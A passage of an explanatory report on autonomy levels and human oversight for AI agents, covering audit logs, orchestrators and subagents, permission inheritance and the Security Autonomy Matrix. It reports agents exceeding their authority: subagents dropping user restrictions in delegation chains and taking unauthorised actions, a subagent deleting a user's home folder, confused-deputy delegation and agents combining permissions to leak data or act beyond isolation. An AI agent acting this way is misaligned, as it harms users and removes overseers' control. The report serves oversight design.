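An auditor investigating the deletion needs to know which level applied when it happened. The mode at the start of the session is not enough if anyone could have changed it later.

Codex can record some of the necessary information. Its logs include the sandbox and approval policy at the start of a conversation, whether each tool request was approved or denied, and whether that decision came from the user or the configuration. OpenAI leaves the export of these logs off by default, so a company that wants them has to enable it before an incident. Approvals by an automatic reviewer should have their own category, because neither the user nor a fixed rule made the decision.

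A useful log would add an entry whenever the level changes, and attach the current level to every action. For the maintenance agent with a W3 baseline, it might contain the following:

| Event | Level in force | Reason for the level | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Session starts | W3 | Company default | None |
| Agent edits and tests the fix | W3 | No change | Allowed by rule |
| Agent proposes the merge | W2 | Class of action | Engineer approves after 4 minutes |
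| Agent proposes the apology | W2 | Class of action | Engineer approves after 3 seconds |
| Agent lists duplicate records | W1 | Class of action | Engineer deletes 12 of the 15 |

For a raised level, the log should also record who raised it, what it covers and when it ends. The response times help distinguish two approvals that would otherwise look the same. Three seconds may be enough to read a short apology, but approving the merge that quickly would suggest that the person hadn't reviewed it carefully.

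## Levels for orchestrators and subagents

A session can involve more than one agent. The maintenance agent might hand the error reports to one agent and the code to another, then combine what they send back. An agent that divides work this way is an orchestrator, and the agents that receive the work are subagents. The engineer may deal only with the orchestrator, even when a subagent is the one that deletes the records.

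### How delegation works

In Claude Code, each type of subagent has a description, and Claude delegates a task to a subagent when the task matches its description. The subagent has its own instructions and tools. According to Anthropic, it starts with an empty conversation unless it copies the current one, and it returns only its final message to the orchestrator. If a subagent reads 40 error reports, the orchestrator receives only a summary of them.

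A subagent also needs credentials, the passwords or digital keys that give it access to other systems. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that these may identify the software running the agent but not the person who asked for the work. The orchestrator also summarises the request and may pass on only part of it. A database could therefore receive a deletion command with no record of which engineer started the work or what she wanted.

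OpenAI's *Subagents*, part of the Codex documentation, describes how a subagent's approval request can appear on the user's screen, labelled with its source, while she is looking at the main conversation. If the run has no way to reach her, the action fails and the orchestrator receives an error.

The user may not have asked for subagents. *Codex CLI v0.142 Delegation Modes and Token Budgets* (Vaughan, 2026) describes one mode in which Codex creates them only on explicit request and a "proactive" mode in which it may create them whenever delegation seems useful.

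### When the user is an AI agent

Feng and colleagues define an agent's user as whoever makes the initial request, human or AI. In their example, a person asks a chatbot a medical question, and the chatbot consults a specialised medical agent. The person is the chatbot's user, and the chatbot is the medical agent's user. If the medical agent asks a follow-up question, it does not become the chatbot's user, because it did not start the exchange.

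Their levels depend on the user's role, so a subagent that asks its orchestrator to approve consequential actions has the same level as one that asks a person. The clean-up subagent could therefore count as supervised when it deletes customer records with the orchestrator's approval, even if no person knows about the deletion. Their proposed test of an agent's level also allows an AI agent to play the user.

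The definition is useful to developers who combine agents. Feng and colleagues point out that if every agent in a system were at Level 1, they would all wait for instructions. If every agent were at Level 5, they might communicate so little that the system would be hard to steer or debug. For this purpose, it makes little difference whether an agent waits for a person or for another agent.

For human oversight, it makes all the difference. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) treats the number of agents and their autonomy as separate properties, and bases its autonomy levels on how much the system does without human approval. A subagent therefore needs two levels:

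- Its *requester level* describes how far it acts without the person or agent that gave it the work.
- Its *human level* describes how far it acts without the nearest responsible person.

If the orchestrator approves each deletion by itself, the clean-up subagent is at W2 relative to the orchestrator and W4 relative to the engineer.

A requester level belongs to the link between two agents. The same subagent might need the maintenance agent's approval before acting but carry out a billing agent's requests without asking for approval, so it would have two requester levels. Its human level depends on every link between the action and a person, and the lack of human involvement in one link is weak evidence about the others.

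The nearest responsible person should be someone who can understand the action and refuse it. Reid and colleagues recommend that an identifiable party answer for each agent's actions, its business process and the limits on it. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) treats the human user as the source of all authority and requires a record that links every privileged action to a chain of delegation. That record helps an investigator identify who authorised the work, but it doesn't show that anyone was watching when the action took place.

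### How much reaches a person

Suppose the clean-up subagent refers every consequential action to a team agent. The team agent decides 90% of these requests itself and passes 10% to the orchestrator, which also decides 90% of the requests it receives and passes the rest to the engineer.

| Who receives the requests | Received | Decided there | Passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team agent | 1,000 | 900 | 100 |
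| Orchestrator | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Engineer | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The share that reaches a person is the product of the shares that the intermediate agents pass on:

0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, or 1%.

The subagent asked for approval 1,000 times, so it is at W2 relative to its requester throughout. The engineer decided ten of those requests.

Ten may be enough if they include the dangerous ones. Suppose five of the 1,000 actions are dangerous, and each intermediate agent recognises and passes on 90% of the dangerous requests it receives. If their mistakes are independent, 81% of the dangerous requests, or about four of the five, reach the engineer. Without the intermediate agents, all five would reach her, but among 995 harmless ones. Anthropic's experiment with paid testers suggests she might then approve most of the dangerous ones.

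A chain of agents can therefore be a better filter than an exhausted person, if somebody checks what it filters out. Reid and colleagues suggest testing human reviewers by inserting known errors into the approval requests they receive. The company could instead insert such errors at the bottom of the chain and count how many reach the engineer.

### Four rules for the level of a system

A company that wants one level for the whole system needs a rule for combining the agents' levels. Three cases, all using human levels, show how the possible rules differ.

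- A reader at W4 summarises error reports for a writer at W2, whose emails the engineer approves.
- An orchestrator at W2 shows the engineer a plan and waits for approval, then gives the work to subagents at W4.
- An orchestrator at W2 creates subagents during the run, and nobody has classified them.

| Rule | Reader and writer | Orchestrator and W4 subagents | Unclassified subagents |
|---|---|---|---|
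| Highest level of any member | W4 | W4 | At least W2 |
| Lowest level of any member | W2 | W2 | At most W2 |
| Level at the human boundary | W2 | W2 | W2 |
| Separate assessment of the whole | W2 for emails, W4 for reading | W4 for actions that the plan leaves open | None until the company limits what they may do |

Taking the highest level overstates the autonomy of the reader and writer, because no email goes out without approval. Adding a harmless test runner at W4 would also raise any system to W4. But the rule gives the right warning about the orchestrator with W4 subagents, and a company can apply it to unclassified subagents by assuming they are at W4.

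The lowest level is the worst choice. It hides everything the W4 subagents do alone, and a company could reduce its system's level to W1 by adding an agent that only gives advice.

The level at the human boundary is the level of the agent a person deals with directly. This level works fairly well for the writer, although the engineer approves emails based on a summary she may not have checked. It fails for the orchestrator with W4 subagents if the approved plan only says "remove duplicate records", because the subagents then decide which records to delete. If the subagents are unclassified, the level stays at W2 no matter how many the orchestrator creates.

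Zheng and colleagues assess the whole system, at least for capability. They put ExxonMobil's drilling-data system at C4 because it coordinates its subagents, whose highest level is C3. The company's well assistant also has a supervisor and specialised subagents, but they put it at C3, mainly because the supervisor follows an established workflow and sends each question to one specialist.

A separate assessment takes more work and covers only the system that the reviewers saw. For subagents created during a run, the reviewers would have to set conditions in advance, such as how many subagents may exist and which tools they may use. Testing also takes a lot of effort. Reid and colleagues note that the number of possible states grows combinatorially with the number of agents, and that runs from the same starting point can end differently. The highest level is a sensible fallback when nobody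 has assessed the whole system.

The orchestrator's freedom to create or contact other agents should also have its own entry. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) distinguishes "executive autonomy", acting without human approval, from "social autonomy", starting unsupervised interactions with other agents. An orchestrator that needs approval for every file edit but creates subagents freely would have low executive autonomy and high social autonomy.

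### What a subagent inherits

Several proposals limit a subagent's permissions to those of its creator. *CAPMAS* (2026) applies the limit to the entire chain, so that an agent can use only the permissions that every participant has:

usable permissions = P(engineer) ∩ P(orchestrator) ∩ P(subagent).

Suppose the engineer and the clean-up subagent are each allowed to read and delete customer records, but the orchestrator is only allowed to read them. The subagent can then read the records but not delete them, because the orchestrator isn't allowed to delete them.

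This rule addresses the "confused deputy" problem, in which an agent that lacks a permission gets another agent to act for it. Reid and colleagues think language-model agents are especially susceptible, because developers generally don't train the models to check the authority behind an instruction. They also describe a variant in which an agent creates a subagent with the missing permission and has it do the work.

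An agent that creates a subagent often has far more permissions than the subtask needs. In an example from *DelegateGuard* (2026), a user asks for a summary of a confidential contract, and the orchestrator delegates the formatting to another agent. The formatting agent doesn't need access to everything the orchestrator can reach, and it doesn't need to keep its access after it finishes. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) also describes the opposite problem, in which an agent with only its own standing permissions may be unable to complete the work. The paper finds no widely deployed system that fully solves this for agents delegating to agents.

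An orchestrator can narrow the permissions it passes to a subagent by adding conditions. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* lists limits on the task, the time, the number of uses and the recipient. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) adds a maximum length for the delegation chain and a requirement that several parties approve. To set these conditions, someone still has to work out what the task requires. *CAPMAS* notes that ensuring a credential can only lose permissions does not determine how many permissions a request in ordinary language warrants.

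In coding tools, subagents inherit autonomy differently from tool access. If a Claude Code orchestrator is in bypass, accept-edits or automatic mode, its subagents inherit that mode. The user can give a particular subagent fewer tools but cannot give it a different mode, such as manual mode under an orchestrator in bypass mode. Anthropic warns that subagents may have different instructions from the main agent and behave with fewer constraints.

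OpenAI similarly applies the user's current session settings to new subagents, even if a subagent's file sets different defaults. An engineer who turns off approvals for a quick repair may therefore turn them off for a subagent that a colleague had configured to ask for approval.

### Limits lost in delegation

A subagent can have suitable permissions and still receive incomplete instructions. *MasDrift* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this problem by giving agents 600 ordinary office tasks in which the user reserved some actions for later approval. In one task, the agents were allowed to check and prepare a batch of payments but not to issue them. The tools for issuing payments were available, and no attacker was involved.

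The researchers compared single agents, networks of equal agents, and hierarchies in which supervisors delegated the work to agents that used the tools. They averaged the results over five models.

| Arrangement | Tasks with an unauthorised action | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0.4% | 85.1% |
| Network of equal agents | 0.7% | 86.1% |
| Hierarchy, one level | 2.7% | 93.9% |
| Hierarchy, two levels | 11.7% | 98.1% |
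| Hierarchy, three levels | 19.8% | 98.6% |

Adding a third level of hierarchy raised the task completion rate by half a percentage point and the rate of unauthorised actions by about eight points. More than 70% of the lost restrictions were lost at the first handoff, regardless of how many levels the hierarchy had. Deeper hierarchies mainly gave agents more opportunities to act after a restriction had been lost.

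The combination of models also mattered. When GPT-5.6 Sol led a hierarchy of agents that used the weaker GPT-5.4 Nano, unauthorised actions occurred in 24.9% of tasks. The rate was 1.0% when every agent used Sol and about 9% when every agent used Nano. Sol often dropped the user's restriction when it restated the task, but it rarely overstepped when it also carried out the work. Testing the two models separately would have given a company little warning of this result.

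The researchers then tried two safeguards. In both, a separate agent first read the user's request and wrote one rule for each tool. Each proposed action received two scores from 0 to 2, one for its fit with the permitted scope and one for whether the user had already authorised it. The action proceeded if the higher score was 0, required confirmation if it was 1, and was blocked if it was 2.

One safeguard kept these rules outside the group of agents and checked every action against them. It reduced unauthorised actions in all six model configurations and lowered task completion by an average of 1.6 percentage points. The other safeguard passed the rules down the chain and let each agent narrow but not widen them. It eliminated unauthorised actions, but it also blocked up to 54.5% of necessary tool requests and lowered task completion by up to 36.3 percentage points. The delegating agents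 could not predict what the agents below them would need, so they narrowed the rules too far.

This is good evidence for checking actions against what the person originally asked for, instead of relying on each agent's instructions to the next. It is less informative about the maintenance agent, because the tasks were artificial and did not include coding. Deeper hierarchies also involved more handoffs and more access to tools, so depth alone may not explain the increase. In the main safeguard tests, the software automatically approved every request for confirmation, so those tests did not measure how well people would have answered.

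Xu and colleagues also describe a coding case from July 2026 in which a user asked a Codex agent to clean up one project folder and a subagent deleted most of the user's home folder. OpenAI traced the problem to an agent that had full access to the file system, which the request had not authorised. A rule that subagents may not exceed their creator's permissions would not have prevented the deletion if the creator also had full access.

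### What permissions do not limit

Suppose a company lets each agent send five emails a day without approval. An orchestrator that creates 20 subagents with this permission can have them send 100 emails a day while each stays within its limit. The company needs a single limit shared by all the agents in the system.

The number of agents can grow quickly if subagents may create their own. If each agent creates b subagents, through d layers, the total is

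b + b² + … + bᵈ.

If each agent starts five subagents and there are three layers of them, one orchestrator ends up with 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 subagents. OpenAI therefore has a setting for the number of simultaneous agent threads, separate from the sandbox policy that subagents inherit. *The Official Codex Subagents Documentation* (Vaughan, 2026) lists the defaults as six threads and one layer of subagents. The thread cap does not limit the total number of subagents over a session, because an orchestrator could close six and open six more.

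Reid and colleagues recommend limits on the number of subagents and the resources they use. They also recommend that stopping an orchestrator should stop its subagents, and that each subagent should have a time limit in case this fails. Without these safeguards, a subagent could keep working with no requester left to answer its questions.

Agents with few permissions can also do together what none of them could do alone. One subagent might have access to customer records but not the internet, while another has access to the internet but not the records. If the orchestrator passes the first subagent's findings to the second, the second can send customer data outside the company. A guard that tracks only what each agent has read would miss this.

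*DelegateGuard* proves that permission checks cannot prevent every such leak. A monitor that ignores both the content and the amount of data cannot stop agents from leaking information to an authorised destination that outsiders can observe. The company would also have to inspect what the agents send.

Agents working together can behave very differently from what their individual levels suggest. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in the July 2026 attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, agents that were meant to be isolated from one another achieved things together that they could not have achieved alone. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend testing the whole system, starting with a few agents and a limited range of actions in an isolated environment.

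A company can do this only for agents it controls. Reid and colleagues divide systems into those that one organisation governs, those that several organisations run under shared rules, and those in open environments with no central authority. A system can move out of the first group even if its owner changes nothing. At Dayos, for example, an employee confirms the agent's solution to a routine IT request. If the employee let an outside assistant answer on her behalf, the request would still show a confirmation, but no person would have checked the solution.

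## Whether per-task levels become an unusable matrix

Autonomy levels are more accurate when they describe smaller units, but a company then needs to assign more levels. The maintenance agent already has different levels for merging code and deleting records, and each might change with the task, the database or the person giving the instructions. A table with a level for every combination could become too large to use.

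### The argument from combinations

The objection has four steps:

1. The right level depends on the task, the tool, the environment and the user.
2. Each of these has many possible values.
3. The number of combinations is the product of those numbers, so it grows quickly.
4. Nobody can assign, test or remember a level for every combination.

Security researchers make a similar case. *Sapien* (2026), which describes a system for enforcing rules on agents, argues that fixed policies fail for general-purpose agents because the same tool call can be right in one task and wrong in another. For example, sending money is appropriate if the user asked the agent to pay a refund. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) adds that policies must become more detailed as a system encounters more contexts, and that people writing rules by hand cannot foresee every context.

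Suppose the software company extends its maintenance agent to 20 tasks and gives it 10 tools. The agent works in three environments (isolated, staging and live) for four groups of users. The full matrix has

20 × 10 × 3 × 4 = 2,400 cells.

One more tool would add 240 cells. A separate level for each of the four stages of a task would bring the total to 9,600.

### The cost of testing every cell

Assigning a level may take a minute, but finding out whether the agent deserves it takes much longer. Suppose the company wants to be 95% confident that the agent fails less than 1% of the time in a given cell. It needs enough trials that an agent with a 1% failure rate would have at most a 5% chance of passing them all. If the trials are independent, this means

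0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1.

The company therefore needs 299 trials without a failure. Statisticians often use a shortcut, the "rule of three", which puts the upper limit on the failure rate at about 3/n and so gives 300 trials. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* recommends a formula that also works for other confidence levels. At 99% confidence, the company would need 459 trials.

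Drug researchers use the rule of three when a side effect has not appeared in a trial. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, they can also apply it to subgroups, such as patients of one age or gender. The limit for a subgroup then depends on the number of patients in that subgroup, just as the limit for a cell depends on the trials in that cell. Testing every cell separately would take

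2,400 × 300 = 720,000 trials.

At one trial a minute, the tests would run nonstop for 500 days. A new model could then make much of the evidence outdated.

Even this total may be too low, because the 95% confidence applies to one cell at a time. If the agent's failure rate were exactly 1% everywhere, about 120 of the 2,400 cells would still pass by luck. To be 95% confident about all the cells at once, the company could divide the 5% risk of error equally among them, which would require 1,073 trials per cell, or about 2.6 million in total. A good agent could also fail the test. An agent with a true failure rate of 0.5% has only a 22% chance of completing 300 trials without a failure.

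The company also needs a reliable way to check the result of each trial, because a trial may fail without producing an error message. In the airline tasks in *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), when an agent broke a policy, no tool error flagged it.

However, the company doesn't need this evidence for every cell. Up to W2, a person takes or approves every action, so if they are paying attention, an unreliable agent mostly wastes their time. The evidence matters most at W3 and W4. The total also assumes that trials in one cell reveal nothing about any other, which is rarely true.

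### Six ways to shrink the matrix

| Method | What remains in the example | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out impossible cells | 320 cells, if each task uses four tools, two environments and two user groups | The agent cannot reach the other cells |
| Set a default and list exceptions | One default and perhaps 100 exceptions | The default is acceptable wherever nobody has written an exception |
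| Group actions into classes | 1,200 cells, with five classes in place of 10 tools | Actions in a class need the same oversight |
| Compute levels by rule | 32 entries for five two-valued properties | Someone knows the properties of each action |
| Share evidence between cells | 2,400 cells, but far fewer trials | Similar cells have similar failure rates |
| Classify only costly or irreversible work | 240 cells, if a tenth of them involve such work | People can recognise that work in advance |

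#### Impossible cells

A cell is impossible only if something prevents the agent from reaching it. If support staff have no access to the live database, and the agent uses their credentials when it works for them, the company can leave out every cell that combines support work with the live database. If it leaves out a cell only because nobody expects that combination, an agent that improvises may reach it anyway. Few combinations are impossible for an agent with a command line, because a command line can do the work of many other tools. The company should therefore block the missing cells with one general rule instead of leaving them blank.

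#### Defaults and exceptions

The Model Context Protocol's cautious default is to treat an unlabelled tool as one that may change or destroy data and reach outside systems, according to its maintainers' blog post (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

Such a default produces a large number of approval requests. *When Neither Side Confirms* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) paired a sample of destructive tools with 25 open-source applications that run agents. In 60.7% of the pairs, the application's default settings let the tool run without enforced human approval. The researchers calculated that this share would fall to 5.4% if every application asked the user first unless a label described the tool as read-only or non-destructive. But for tools that the researchers judged non-destructive, the share of pairs in which the user gets a request would rise from 32.5% to 82.6%.

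An automatic filter had flagged every tool in that second comparison as suspicious, so the increase might be smaller for ordinary tools. But users who receive that many unnecessary requests will probably ask for exceptions. Each exception needs an owner, and the list of exceptions can gradually become another per-task matrix.

#### Classes of action

Grouping works best if the classes replace tasks as well as tools. Five classes, three environments and four user groups make only 60 cells. But a class can include actions that need different levels, such as editing a separate branch and merging login code, which both change code. Splitting the class solves this problem but makes the matrix larger.

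#### Levels computed by rule

A sixth property would double the 32 combinations in Ghanem's rule to 64, and five properties with three values each would give 243. These numbers are manageable, but someone still has to determine the value of each property. If all five could differ in every cell, the company would need 12,000 yes-or-no judgements. The real number is usually much lower. For example, if reversibility depends only on the tool and the environment, 30 judgements are enough for that property.

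Suppliers of tools could provide some of this information. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) examined the labels of 98,291 tools from the Model Context Protocol's official registry. The protocol has four labels for a tool's behaviour, and each can be true, false or missing, giving 81 possible combinations. Of these, 66 appeared, but the three most common covered 75.8% of the tools.

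A rule with a few entries could therefore cover most tools, but one publisher supplied 45% of the tools and used the same labels for many of them. Of the remaining tools, 47.2% had no labels, so the rule can only apply its default to them.

Labels can also be false, and each describes only one tool. The protocol's maintainers point out that the risk of an email search tool depends on whether the agent can also read an attacker's text and send data outside the company, so a rule based on the email tool alone will miss that risk.

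#### Shared evidence

If 20 cells had the same failure rate, the company could run 15 trials in each and treat them as one test of 300. But suppose the agent never fails in 19 of the cells and fails 10% of the time in the other. Its average failure rate is 0.5%, and it has about a 21% chance of completing all 300 trials without a failure. If it does, the company would correctly conclude that the average is below 1% but would not know about the bad cell.

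The airline experiment shows how much tasks can differ in difficulty. A cheap model succeeded in 29.6% of single attempts. If every task had been equally hard and the attempts independent, it would have succeeded in all five attempts on about 0.2% of tasks. It did so on 8.0%, which suggests that some tasks were reliably easy for it and others much harder. An average success rate would be misleading for both kinds of task.

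Statistical models can share evidence more cautiously. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) estimates reliability for each domain and for the model as a whole. Its definition of reliability still assumes that successes and failures are independent and have a constant probability. An agent that repeats one misunderstanding throughout a session violates that assumption.

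Software testers can also avoid testing every combination by choosing a smaller set that includes every pair of values. According to *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a page from NIST, the US standards institute, most software failures depend on one or two factors, and progressively fewer depend on three or more. A fault might appear only when the agent uses the command line on the live database, whoever the user is. In the company example, 200 well-chosen combinations cover every pair. Running 300 trials of each would take 60,000 trials, a twelfth of the original total.

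NIST's finding comes from conventional software, which usually fails every time the same conditions occur. An agent may fail only occasionally, and nobody has established that its failures depend on so few factors. The result also depends on how the company defines the factors, as *M³-Test* (2026) explains for AI systems that answer questions about images. If the company treats each combination of tool and environment as one factor with 30 values, it needs at least 600 combinations to cover every pair, but these include every combination of task, tool and environment.

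Coverage figures can create false confidence too. *AgentAssay* (2026) defines tool coverage as the share of an agent's tools that a set of tests uses, and notes that one trivial call counts as much as many varied ones. For example, a test that only lists some files would count the command line as covered, even though the agent could also use it to delete the customer database.

#### Only costly or irreversible work

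This method saves the most effort for the least risk, if the company also has a cautious default for actions nobody has assessed. It can still miss steps that are harmless individually but harmful together, so the company should also look for dangerous combinations of permissions.

### The Security Autonomy Matrix

Lenny Zeltser's Security Autonomy Matrix (August 2026) combines several of these methods. Zeltser, a security specialist, summarises it for SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation. It is a table for recording how much authority a company gives its security agents, with one row for each workflow in which a mistake could be costly or hard to reverse. Each row has a separate level for each class of action:

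- *Read*: querying data. A wrong read changes nothing but may expose sensitive information.
- *Write*: making a change that the agent can undo by itself in the same system.
- *Send*: communicating with anyone outside the team.
- *Spend*: committing money, credits or computing quota.
- *Delete*: removing something that can return only from a saved copy or by being rebuilt, if at all.

Zeltser's five levels (manual, advisory, supervised, conditional and independent) correspond to W0 to W4, although he also expects a person to audit the agent's work at the top level. A row for the maintenance agent might look like this:

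| Column | Entry for the running example |
|---|---|
| Workflow | Handling a login fault, starting with a customer's report |
| Read | W4: internal error reports |
| Write | W3: edits on separate branches only; merges need approval |
| Send | W2: apologies to customers |
| Spend | W3: up to $50 of computing per session for isolated tests |
| Delete | W1: the agent lists duplicate records, and an engineer deletes them |
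| Accountable person | Head of platform engineering, by name and title |
| Gate | The engineer on duty approves merges and emails |
| Remaining risk and safeguard | A bad merge could lock customers out, so the engineer keeps the previous version ready |
| What reopens the decision | One harmful merge, two wrong emails in a quarter, or a new model |
| Expiry | 31 March 2027 |

The row is much more useful than a single level for the agent. If the company grouped its 20 tasks into eight workflows, it would have at most 40 levels to maintain. The entries still specify environments in their wording, such as "separate branches only", and the software has to enforce that wording.

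Some actions also fit the classes badly. Edits and merges are both "Write", so the entry needs a limit to distinguish them. Stopping a program counts as "Delete" in Zeltser's scheme, because nothing restores what was in its memory. If the maintenance agent's test froze, the engineer would have to stop the test herself unless the company added an exception.

Backups don't change an action's class. Zeltser's reason is that a backup may be missing or out of date when someone needs it. Backups can still justify a higher level within the class. This keeps the classes stable, but a reader has to check the safeguards as well as the class to understand why two deletions have different levels.

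The expiry date limits how long an outdated decision can remain in force. When a row expires, every level above W2 drops to W2 until the accountable person renews the row. The maintenance agent would then have to send an approval request for each error report it reads. Zeltser intends this inconvenience to encourage prompt renewal, but it might equally encourage a manager to renew the row without looking at the evidence.

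The evidence may be thin even if she does look. Zeltser suggests that a quarter without errors can justify a higher level. If the agent made 40 merges in that quarter, the upper limit on its failure rate is about 7.5% by the rule of three. At the same pace, it would need almost two years to reach 300 merges. A quarter without errors can reasonably justify more freedom with actions that people can reverse, but not with deletions.

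The matrix is a practitioner's proposal, and Zeltser invented the values in its sample rows. He asks readers for feedback but reports no organisation that has adopted the matrix and no test of whether two people would fill it in the same way.

There is some evidence about a simpler judgement, whether a tool is destructive. Yao and colleagues had two AI models classify 366 tools independently, and the models agreed on 89% of them. Most of the tools were destructive, so the models would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.70, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Two people then discussed a sample of 60 tools and were sure about 56 of them. Their conclusions matched the models' on 51 of those 56, with a kappa of 0.75.

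In all five disagreements, the models called an action, such as renaming a project, destructive and the people considered it harmless or reversible. Zeltser's boundary between "Write" and "Delete" depends on a similar judgement about reversibility, so people will probably disagree there too. His written test for that boundary may help, but someone would have to measure whether it does.

### Three readers of the matrix

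The size of the matrix causes different problems for the software that enforces the levels, the auditors who check them and the users who have to act on them.

Software can look up an entry almost instantly, whether the matrix has 2,400 entries or several million. But it must first identify the right entry, which is hard if the level depends on a task with unclear boundaries. A larger matrix makes this harder only if it also draws finer distinctions.

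An auditor can check a random sample of the matrix. If about 300 entries all match the permission settings, she can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all entries are wrong. A larger matrix hardly requires a larger sample. But 1% of a 2,400-entry matrix is 24 entries, and one of them might allow the agent to delete customer records. A random sample of 300 has only a one-in-eight chance of including that entry. She should therefore check every entry for work where a mistake would be serious or irreversible, and sample the rest. Size becomes an obstacle for her when there are too many of these high-stakes entries to check.

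The user needs only a small part of the matrix at any moment. Once the task, environment and user group are fixed, only 10 of the 2,400 cells apply, one for each tool. In the running example, only three of the six actions require the engineer to act, and the software can remind her when one of them comes up.

A large matrix is a serious obstacle for her if she has to configure it or work out which cell she is in. Current products give her limited help. The Model Context Protocol's maintainers reported in March 2026 that no application using the protocol showed a tool's labels in its approval requests or let users filter tools by them. The closest feature in use was GitHub's read-only mode, which about 17% of users had enabled. A single switch may suit many people better than a detailed matrix, and a buyer may want only one public label.

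### Who writes and reviews the entries

Fast software does not answer the objection that nobody can assign all the levels, because it enforces a wrong entry as reliably as a correct one. The software may also contain errors. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) examined developers' tests for the software around AI models. The tests covered every outcome for only 15 of 30 policy guards, which are the points where a program checks whether something may go ahead. No other type of decision in the comparison had a better result.

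Entries written by hand also have to be renewed. If the company renewed all 2,400 cells twice a year, its staff would make 4,800 decisions a year, or about 19 every working day. At 10 minutes each, this would take 800 hours. Renewing eight rows twice a year, at two hours per row each time, would take 32 hours.

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) lists several other sources for an agent's permissions, including AI models, automatic rules and users' approvals. A model could write permissions for one task at a time, so nobody has to fill in the full matrix beforehand. In *Progent* (2025), a model drafts the rules from the user's request and the list of tools, then updates them as the agent learns more.

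Tsai and Bagdasarian tested a related system called Conseca on 20 invented computer tasks. Before each task, a model writes a policy with a reason for every rule, and ordinary software enforces the policy. The model receives only information that the developer trusts, so an attacker's email cannot influence the policy.

| Policy | Average tasks completed, out of 20 | Blocked inappropriate email forwarding? |
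|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | No |
| Fixed, everything except deletion allowed | 12.2 | No |
| Fixed, no changes allowed | 0.0 | Yes |
| Written for each task by a model | 12.0 | Yes |

Conseca completed almost as many tasks as the permissive policy and allowed the forwarding only when the user had asked the agent to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. That is promising for levels that depend on the task, but the test used a small set of artificial tasks and one planted email, so it shows little about how often the model would write a bad policy for a real company.

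Developers can ask users to approve Conseca's policy before the task begins, but users would then have to read a new set of technical rules for each task. They might soon approve these policies as quickly as people approve repeated requests for single actions. If nobody reads the policy, the model that wrote it effectively sets how much autonomy another model has.

*ActGov* (2026) gives people a more manageable task. A model proposes rules, and the system deploys them only if a formal check proves that they preserve certain security requirements. The maintenance agent's company could write a short list of these requirements, such as that no rule may let the agent delete live customer records. Its staff could review ten requirements carefully, however many detailed rules the model produced. The check cannot reveal a requirement they forgot to write, so they would still need to examine the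 rules for the most damaging actions themselves.

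## Reducing many levels to one public label

A buyer comparing 30 agent products wants one entry per product that fits in a spreadsheet column, rather than 30 matrices to read. Journalists have room for only one number in a headline. Regulators want a single label because they have to specify where a duty begins, and "from Level 3" is simpler to write than a list of every permission that matters.

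These are reasonable wishes, but the maintenance agent has six levels, one for each action. Combining them into one label requires a formula, and the label can depend more on the choice of formula than on anything the agent does.

### Seven formulas for one agent

The levels of the six actions, from reading reports (a) to deleting customer records (f), are 4, 3, 4, 2, 2 and 1. Their mean is 16/6, or about 2.67.

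That figure counts each kind of action once, although the agent reads far more often than it sends emails. Suppose a session contains 200 actions: 120 reads, 50 edits, 24 test runs, three merges, two emails and one proposed deletion. Weighted by frequency, the mean is

(120×4 + 50×3 + 24×4 + 3×2 + 2×2 + 1×1) / 200 = 737/200 ≈ 3.69.

The company could also weight each kind of action by the cost of a serious mistake. Suppose such a mistake costs $10 for a read or a test, $100 for an edit, $20,000 for a merge, $500 for an email and $100,000 for a deletion. The weighted mean is then only 1.17.

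The third column below shows what would happen to each label if the company let the agent delete customer records on its own, which would raise (f) from W1 to W4.

| Formula | Label now | Label if the agent deletes alone | What a reader cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest level | W4 | W4 | That people decide on merges, emails and deletions |
| Lowest level | W1 | W2 | That most of the work needs no approval |
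| Mean of the six | 2.67 | 3.17 | Which actions are far from the mean |
| Median of the six | 2.5 | 3.5 | How far the other levels are from the middle |
| Mean weighted by frequency | 3.69 | 3.70 | The rules for rare actions |
| Share of actions at W3 or above | 97% | 97.5% | Which actions make up the rest |
| Mean weighted by cost | 1.17 | 3.66 | The 194 routine actions |

Letting the agent delete customer records on its own would be the most dangerous change the company could make, but it would not change the highest level and would barely change the frequency-weighted mean. The cost-weighted mean would more than triple, but it depends on the company's own estimates.

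Each formula suits some companies. A seller advertising its agent's independence will prefer the highest level or the 97%, while a company whose legal duties increase with its agent's level will prefer the lowest. Weighting by cost makes a company look cautious if it has restricted its agent's most expensive actions.

The 97% is the most persuasive of these figures because it is true, as 194 of the 200 actions go ahead without approval. But it could easily mislead a reader into thinking that people have almost nothing left to do. The deletion is still reserved for an engineer, and customers cannot log in until she approves a merge.

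Frequency is also easy to inflate. If the agent reads another 800 error reports in the same session, the weighted mean rises to 3.94 and the share to 99.4%, although the engineer's role doesn't change.

The highest level is harder to inflate this way, but it conveys very little. Five possible levels for each of six actions give 5⁶ = 15,625 possible assignments. In 11,529 of them (74%), at least one action is at W4, so the label is W4.

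No single level describes this agent well. W4 and W2 each match two of the six actions, and the other levels match one or none.

### Levels are not quantities

Calculating the three means also requires treating the levels as equally spaced, but they are only ordered categories. W3 gives the agent more autonomy than W2, but nobody has shown that the step from W2 to W3 is as large as the step from W3 to W4.

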